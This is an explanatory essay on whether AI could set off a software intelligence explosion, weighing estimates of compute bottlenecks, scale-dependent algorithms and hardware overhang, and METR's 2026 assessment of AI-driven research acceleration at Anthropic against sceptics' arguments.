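| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that a figure from manufacturing applies to AI research. AI researchers can test many ideas on small networks, whereas a factory can't save much by making smaller washing machines. The economic estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or millions. Over longer periods, economists tend to find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of. Factories take years to reorganise, but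 Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six. This is only a few people's guess, but it is about as large as the total gain the manufacturing figure would allow from an unlimited workforce.

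Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He says that where it falls in that range matters little early in an explosion, but judging by the table, it seems to matter fairly soon. With a thousand times as much labour, progress is three times faster at 0 than at −0.2. In 2025 he estimated a 10% to 40% chance that better software would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, without more hardware.

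The formula also treats labour and compute alike, so anyone who accepts −0.4 must accept that, with a fixed number of researchers, unlimited chips could make progress only 5.7 times as fast. AI companies' computing power has grown far faster than their staff, so by now they should gain very little from buying more chips, yet they are still buying as many as they can. The sceptic can answer that useful experiments have come to need more computing power, so the companies need many more chips just to run the same number.

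### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Researchers need chips only to run experiments. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a network of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on networks of that ability. They can also run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then double, so Y doubles whatever the value of ρ. Davidson argues that this undermines the objection, which depends on one input staying fixed.

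A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of the company's largest run. A better algorithm makes the experiment and the largest run more powerful by the same proportion, so the company can still run only as many experiments as before.

Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He adds that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is decent evidence that the chip supply doesn't limit software progress very tightly, but it isn't conclusive, because the number of researchers grew a lot over those years, which may have made up for the lost experiments.

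### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ from AI research itself. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

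ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/c) + constant

where w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ from how much more compute per employee the companies used as it became cheaper relative to wages.

They estimated σ in two ways. When they treated research compute as the input, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they used the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

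The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay the same while the price of compute falls tenfold, and a company responds by using 50 times as much compute per researcher. Its use of compute per researcher has risen by more than the price has fallen, so σ is above 1 (about 1.7). But suppose the compute used in its largest training run has also grown 100-fold. An experiment that takes 1% of that run's compute now costs ten times as much, and the company can run only half as many per researcher. The number of experiments has fallen by much less than their price has risen, so σ is about 0.3, and the company seems to have had trouble replacing experiments with labour.

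Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. They have better data for the first. But taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct input.

The data are weak for both versions, especially the second. AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI's research spending was a third of its training spending in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which makes it hard to learn what companies do when it changes. For the first version, σ stayed well above 1 in most of their checks, but it fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

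If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits how much research effort can grow. Progress could then keep accelerating only if proportional improvements got easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even in the borderline case where σ is 1 and there is no ceiling, an explosion is harder to reach than the estimates of r suggest. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put compute's share of AI research spending at about two thirds. On that figure, doubling labour alone contributes a third as much as doubling both labour and compute, so an explosion would require r to be above 3, not 1. Their central estimates of r were both below 2. This assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute needed for experiments. If it reduces that as fast as it reduces the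 compute needed to run AI researchers, the threshold returns to 1. So how much researchers can learn from small experiments may matter more than the exact value of σ.

### Ideas that work best on large computers

Small experiments are least useful for finding improvements that help only large models. Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the main families of language models since about 2017 and sorted their improvements by whether the benefit appeared at small scale. In an article published by Epoch AI in May 2025, Josephson reported the team's conclusion that the largest advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

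They also tested some improvements on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three improvements that work at any size reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of about 3.5. Published gains from improvements that depend on scale were much larger, at 10 to 50 times or more. Josephson suggested that such improvements might account for 99% of the total gain.

The team didn't test each improvement at many sizes, so its classification relied partly on the literature. The Gundlach team's later comparison of transformers with LSTMs complicates the conclusion. Forethought reports that the transformer was already about 28 times as efficient as the LSTM with only 10¹⁷ FLOP of training, which a single H100 running at full speed performs in under two minutes. Researchers could therefore have seen that the transformer was better without large machines, though they would have needed them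 to see how valuable it would become. The Chinchilla correction supports the objection better, because the old and new rules give about the same results at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Theory can sometimes replace a large experiment. One of the Chicago team's examples was multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that reduces the memory it needs. Its benefits were not obvious in the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew. A commenter on the Epoch AI article objected that anyone could have predicted the benefit at large scale from first principles. AI researchers who were good at such predictions could save their large experiments for ideas whose benefits they can't predict.

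Josephson also replied to Davidson's point about extrapolation, noting that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have been enormous a few years ago. He thinks experiments of this size are probably enough to identify promising ideas without constant frontier-scale runs. Needing experiments this large favours companies with a lot of compute, but it doesn't count strongly against a software explosion at one of those companies, because it would already own the chips.

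But a large AI workforce would have to share its chips. If a company divided 100,000 H100s equally among a million AI researchers, each would get a tenth of a chip, or at most about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP a month. That is plenty for comparing a transformer with an LSTM, but at about that scale the Chinchilla correction is still invisible. The researchers could pool their compute for larger tests, but then most of them would be waiting for results.

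### How much would fixed chips shrink the gains?

Some software improvements help more at larger scales, so they keep becoming more valuable after they are found, as long as training runs grow. With chips fixed, that growth in value would also stop. By Forethought's figures, the efficiency of language-model software doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If research inputs were the same in both cases, the slower rate would roughly halve r, lowering an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.6.

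In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence makes estimates of r too high, but argues that the error is probably small if AI companies measure their progress every few months. Training runs have little time to grow between measurements, and each measurement compares new algorithms with recent ones. If both are transformers, the comparison excludes the transformer's growing advantage over older networks.

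Davidson illustrates the remaining error with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To measure the gain it would have made on fixed chips, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times.

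The corrected gain, measured in doublings, is about a quarter smaller, and r falls by the same proportion. This would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold for an explosion. The correction should be smaller if companies measure more often, because training compute grows less between measurements. If it triples each year, for example, it grows by about a third in three months.

Davidson is guessing about how the companies measure progress. His argument also applies better to their private figures than to many published estimates of r, which use rates of software progress measured over several years when training runs were growing rapidly. He therefore asks AI companies to publish how well their new algorithms perform with the previous year's compute, and how much compute the old algorithms would need to match the new ones. Outsiders can't easily produce these figures because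 they lack the algorithms and the chips.

Even correct measurements wouldn't show how many new ideas remain to be found on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought suggests thinking of each scale of computing as opening a new pool of possible improvements. With chips fixed, researchers would use up the current pool and no new one would open, so progress could slow more than past rates suggest. But the pools needn't be equally large. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might be able to use many algorithms that are useless at 10²⁷. Scale dependence therefore weakens the case for an explosion on today's chips, but it matters less for one that starts after another decade of building data centres.

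### Proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from statistics on past progress and should run experiments instead. They suggest giving AI researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improves the software. If researchers with a tenth of the chips made nearly as much progress, compute would be a weak bottleneck. Company data can confuse the effects of chips and talent, because successful companies can afford both more chips and better researchers. Random assignment would remove this problem. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

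A trial with human researchers could change the ratio of labour to compute only modestly, so it would provide little evidence about the effect of a millionfold increase in labour. Varying the number of AI agents that share a fixed set of chips would test a wider range of ratios, but the agents would need to be good enough at research for the results to carry over to better ones.

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that outperform alternatives in small training runs still do so in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can do most of their work on small models. They suggest separate experiments on how much software progress comes from better data. These proposals are limited in practice because checking an algorithm at the largest scale takes a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

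### If the software arrives late

In a 2010 talk, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered the opposite of a chip shortage, a case where chips are plentiful because the software took so long to invent. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises their argument that an intelligence explosion would be more sudden the later it came.

If hardware limits AI progress, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer big enough to run it. That computer will have little room for extra copies, so the AI's contribution to research can grow only about as fast as the supply of hardware. But if researchers lack the right algorithm, hardware will keep improving while they look for it. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". For example, suppose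 computers at a given price double in power every two years, and the algorithm arrives 20 years after the first computer that could have run one copy of the AI. A computer at the same price will then run about 1,000 copies.

Shulman and Sandberg had some reason to think software was the limit. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about 20-fold, but AI had not improved as dramatically. Like Yudkowsky, they pointed to work that has to be done one step after another, however many researchers there are.

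Since then, AI has advanced largely through bigger training runs, which looks more like their hardware-limited case. But an overhang could still exist if the brain uses a much more efficient learning algorithm that nobody has found. If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power is right and one H100 could run such an algorithm at human speed, a company with 100,000 H100s that discovered it could have the equivalent of 100,000 new researchers almost at once, provided the chips had enough memory. These researchers would have to share the chips with their experiments, but many of the experiments would also need much less computing power if the algorithm learned as efficiently as a person.

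Sandberg thought a late, sudden explosion would be especially dangerous, because years of disappointing progress would leave societies unprepared and there would be little time to make the AI safe. He mentioned slowing hardware progress as one precaution, but doubted anyone would want to. Slower hardware progress would shrink the overhang and leave researchers with fewer chips for finding the missing algorithm.

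## Is AI already speeding up the improvement of AI software?

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research. AI now does a growing share of it at the leading companies, so researchers can look for the feedback directly. If AI's help matters much, those companies' models should be improving faster than before, by more than extra chips and staff can explain.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

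The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. They also examined training compute, staff numbers, records of how much the company used AI, and benchmark scores, including scores for some unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work.

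METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only how precisely the tests measure each model, which leaves out much of the uncertainty. When METR changed other choices, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

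From all the evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and many of Anthropic's tests are becoming too easy to measure its best models well.

METR had seen Anthropic's internal compute figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Training compute was growing, but its growth had not sped up.

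Interviewees also described several other causes. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI added about 80% to the old pace and everything else added about 20%. People were still in charge of the work. AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

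The 80% figure is a guess, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not looking for reasons to find one.

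### One late bend, or something new?

In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In the public version of the index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance were now doubling the pace again, one might expect OpenAI, which had already adopted reasoning training, to have sped up a second time. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once.

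This explanation fits the size of the change without attributing any of it to AI. But it relies on sparse public data, and METR had seen Anthropic's internal figures on this kind of training. METR may have had good reasons to reject the explanation, but no one else can judge them because of the redactions.

Anthropic's release of a larger line of models, called Mythos, in 2026 might also explain part of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted it quite well. The results for public models alone could also fit a jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The results for newer internal models make that less likely, and according to Mowshowitz they raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

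### What the companies measure

Companies' own figures show very rapid growth in their use of AI. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new Claude model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and an early Mythos model made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

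Dwarkesh Patel cites two more figures in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). By Anthropic's count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day in one summer.

None of these figures measures how fast the models improve. A researcher can write code eight times faster and still wait just as long for the training run that tests it. Staff estimates of their own speed have the same weakness. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the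 way it framed its questions.

Even Anthropic's overall estimate of how much AI had sped up its research depended on which version of its August risk report one read. According to Benzinga (2026), the public version described the research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Anthropic thought its own central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low.

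In October 2026, Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). On the public index, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and closer to the top than any Gemini model since February. Apparently, a company could do much to catch up without a measurable speed-up from AI.

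In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress, because Kavukcuoglu was describing what caused the gains, not whether they were coming faster. Both could be correct if improvements are getting harder to find, since AI could then contribute a great deal and only keep the pace from falling.

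### From twice as fast to ten times

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace must have required a much larger boost to researchers.

The argument starts from effective compute, which grows through both better software and larger training runs. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If software normally supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figures.

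Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the pace is proportional to

√(labour × compute for experiments)

With no extra compute, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the multiple to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. By this estimate, the speedup is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day.

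If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other, the boost has to be even larger. With the manufacturing figure from the previous section, tripling the pace of software progress would take about 22 times as much labour.

Cotra notes that ten is close to the twelve in the staff polls. This is weak confirmation because the polls were informal and the ten depends on METR's uncertain figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely. If much of the acceleration came from reasoning training, it would not require researchers to work anywhere near ten times as fast.

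Cotra then argues that the speed-up could compound. Better models would further speed up researchers, who would then build still better models sooner. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls it naive. This is the weakest step, because AI's help has to grow faster than improvements get harder to find, and a large boost today doesn't show that it will.

Patel reaches a similar conclusion from mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as answers, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a method trains better models. Much of AI research consists of patiently trying combinations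 of known ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because its main ingredients already existed.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof without training anything, but a new training method needs an experiment, sometimes a large one. The transformer is a favourable example because its advantage was visible in small models. AI may find ideas like that very quickly and still have to wait for chips to test ideas that small models can't test.

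### Why faster tasks might not mean faster progress

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for self-improvement to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, from a different model, imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

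Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the argument in four parts: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in its ability should speed research up by less than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and there was no sign of acceleration. Smith adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas did find an acceleration, but also found that each unit of progress required increasing research spending.

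For the first part, Naam has since used data on real work at OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares these data with a projection from benchmarks, which implied that the best model in September could complete tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours, with 80% reliability. The central figures for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the projection was 133 and 177 times too high, respectively.

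That is good evidence against assuming that benchmark results carry over to ordinary research. But a researcher who hands AI dozens of 12-minute tasks a day could work much faster. The weakest part of Naam's case is now the claim that there was no acceleration, because METR published its assessment about six weeks later. Naam replies that Anthropic should publish the evidence it redacted.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to how people interpret Anthropic's chart of Claude's growing share of the work. He argues that a company can give a task to AI without fully automating it, and can automate many tasks without automating the whole process or making faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write almost all their code, but they still need people and release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan expects people to keep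 doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, such as deciding what to do next. AI could also make research less varied if everyone uses similar models.

The software-engineering comparison is the weakest part of this argument, because a product's success depends on customers as well as code, while AI researchers can often measure directly whether a training method worked. METR also measured how quickly the models improved, which is much closer to overall progress than a count of automated tasks. And even if people still had to do a tenth of the work, automating the rest could make the whole process up to ten times faster.

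### What would an r above 1 look like?

Even if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, r could still be below 1, the threshold above which software progress would keep accelerating on fixed chips. Suppose a new tool lets every researcher do twice as much. In the formula S ∝ R^r, the growth rate of software efficiency is r times the growth rate of total research. The tool doubles the growth rate of total research, so it also doubles the growth rate of software efficiency, whether r is 0.3 or 3.

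The boost then fades as the total of past research catches up. If the number of researchers doubles every year, software improves at 1.33 times the old pace after one year and 1.14 times after two. AI's help has to keep growing to hold the pace at double, and it has to grow even faster to raise the pace further.

According to dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's scores now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies that they rose by about 15 a year before the change. The table starts from roughly those figures and shows three ways the pace could develop if the whole change came from better software.

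| Points per year | At the change | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles researchers' output once | 30 | 20 | 17 |
| AI's help grows just fast enough to hold the pace | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Each improvement makes the next ones come faster | 30 | 45 | 90 |

The last row is a hyperbola, the kind of curve that an r above 1 would produce if AI did all the research. METR had only about a year of scores since the change, from a small number of models, which is too little to tell these patterns apart. Epoch AI tested whether straight lines or curves such as hyperbolas better predicted held-out results on four measures of AI capability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, but it seemed to come from reasoning models. A single new training method could speed up progress once without any compounding.

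A pace that keeps rising would be more informative, but it still wouldn't show that r is above 1. While AI is taking over more of the research, progress can speed up even if r is below 1, because fewer tasks have to wait for people. That source of acceleration ends once AI has taken over all the tasks. The clearest sign that r is above 1 would be software doubling in less and less time after AI already does nearly all the research, even allowing for any new chips. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic plausibly gets near full automation by the end of 2027. Until AI reaches that point, even a steady pace would not show that r is below 1, because people could still be slowing the research.
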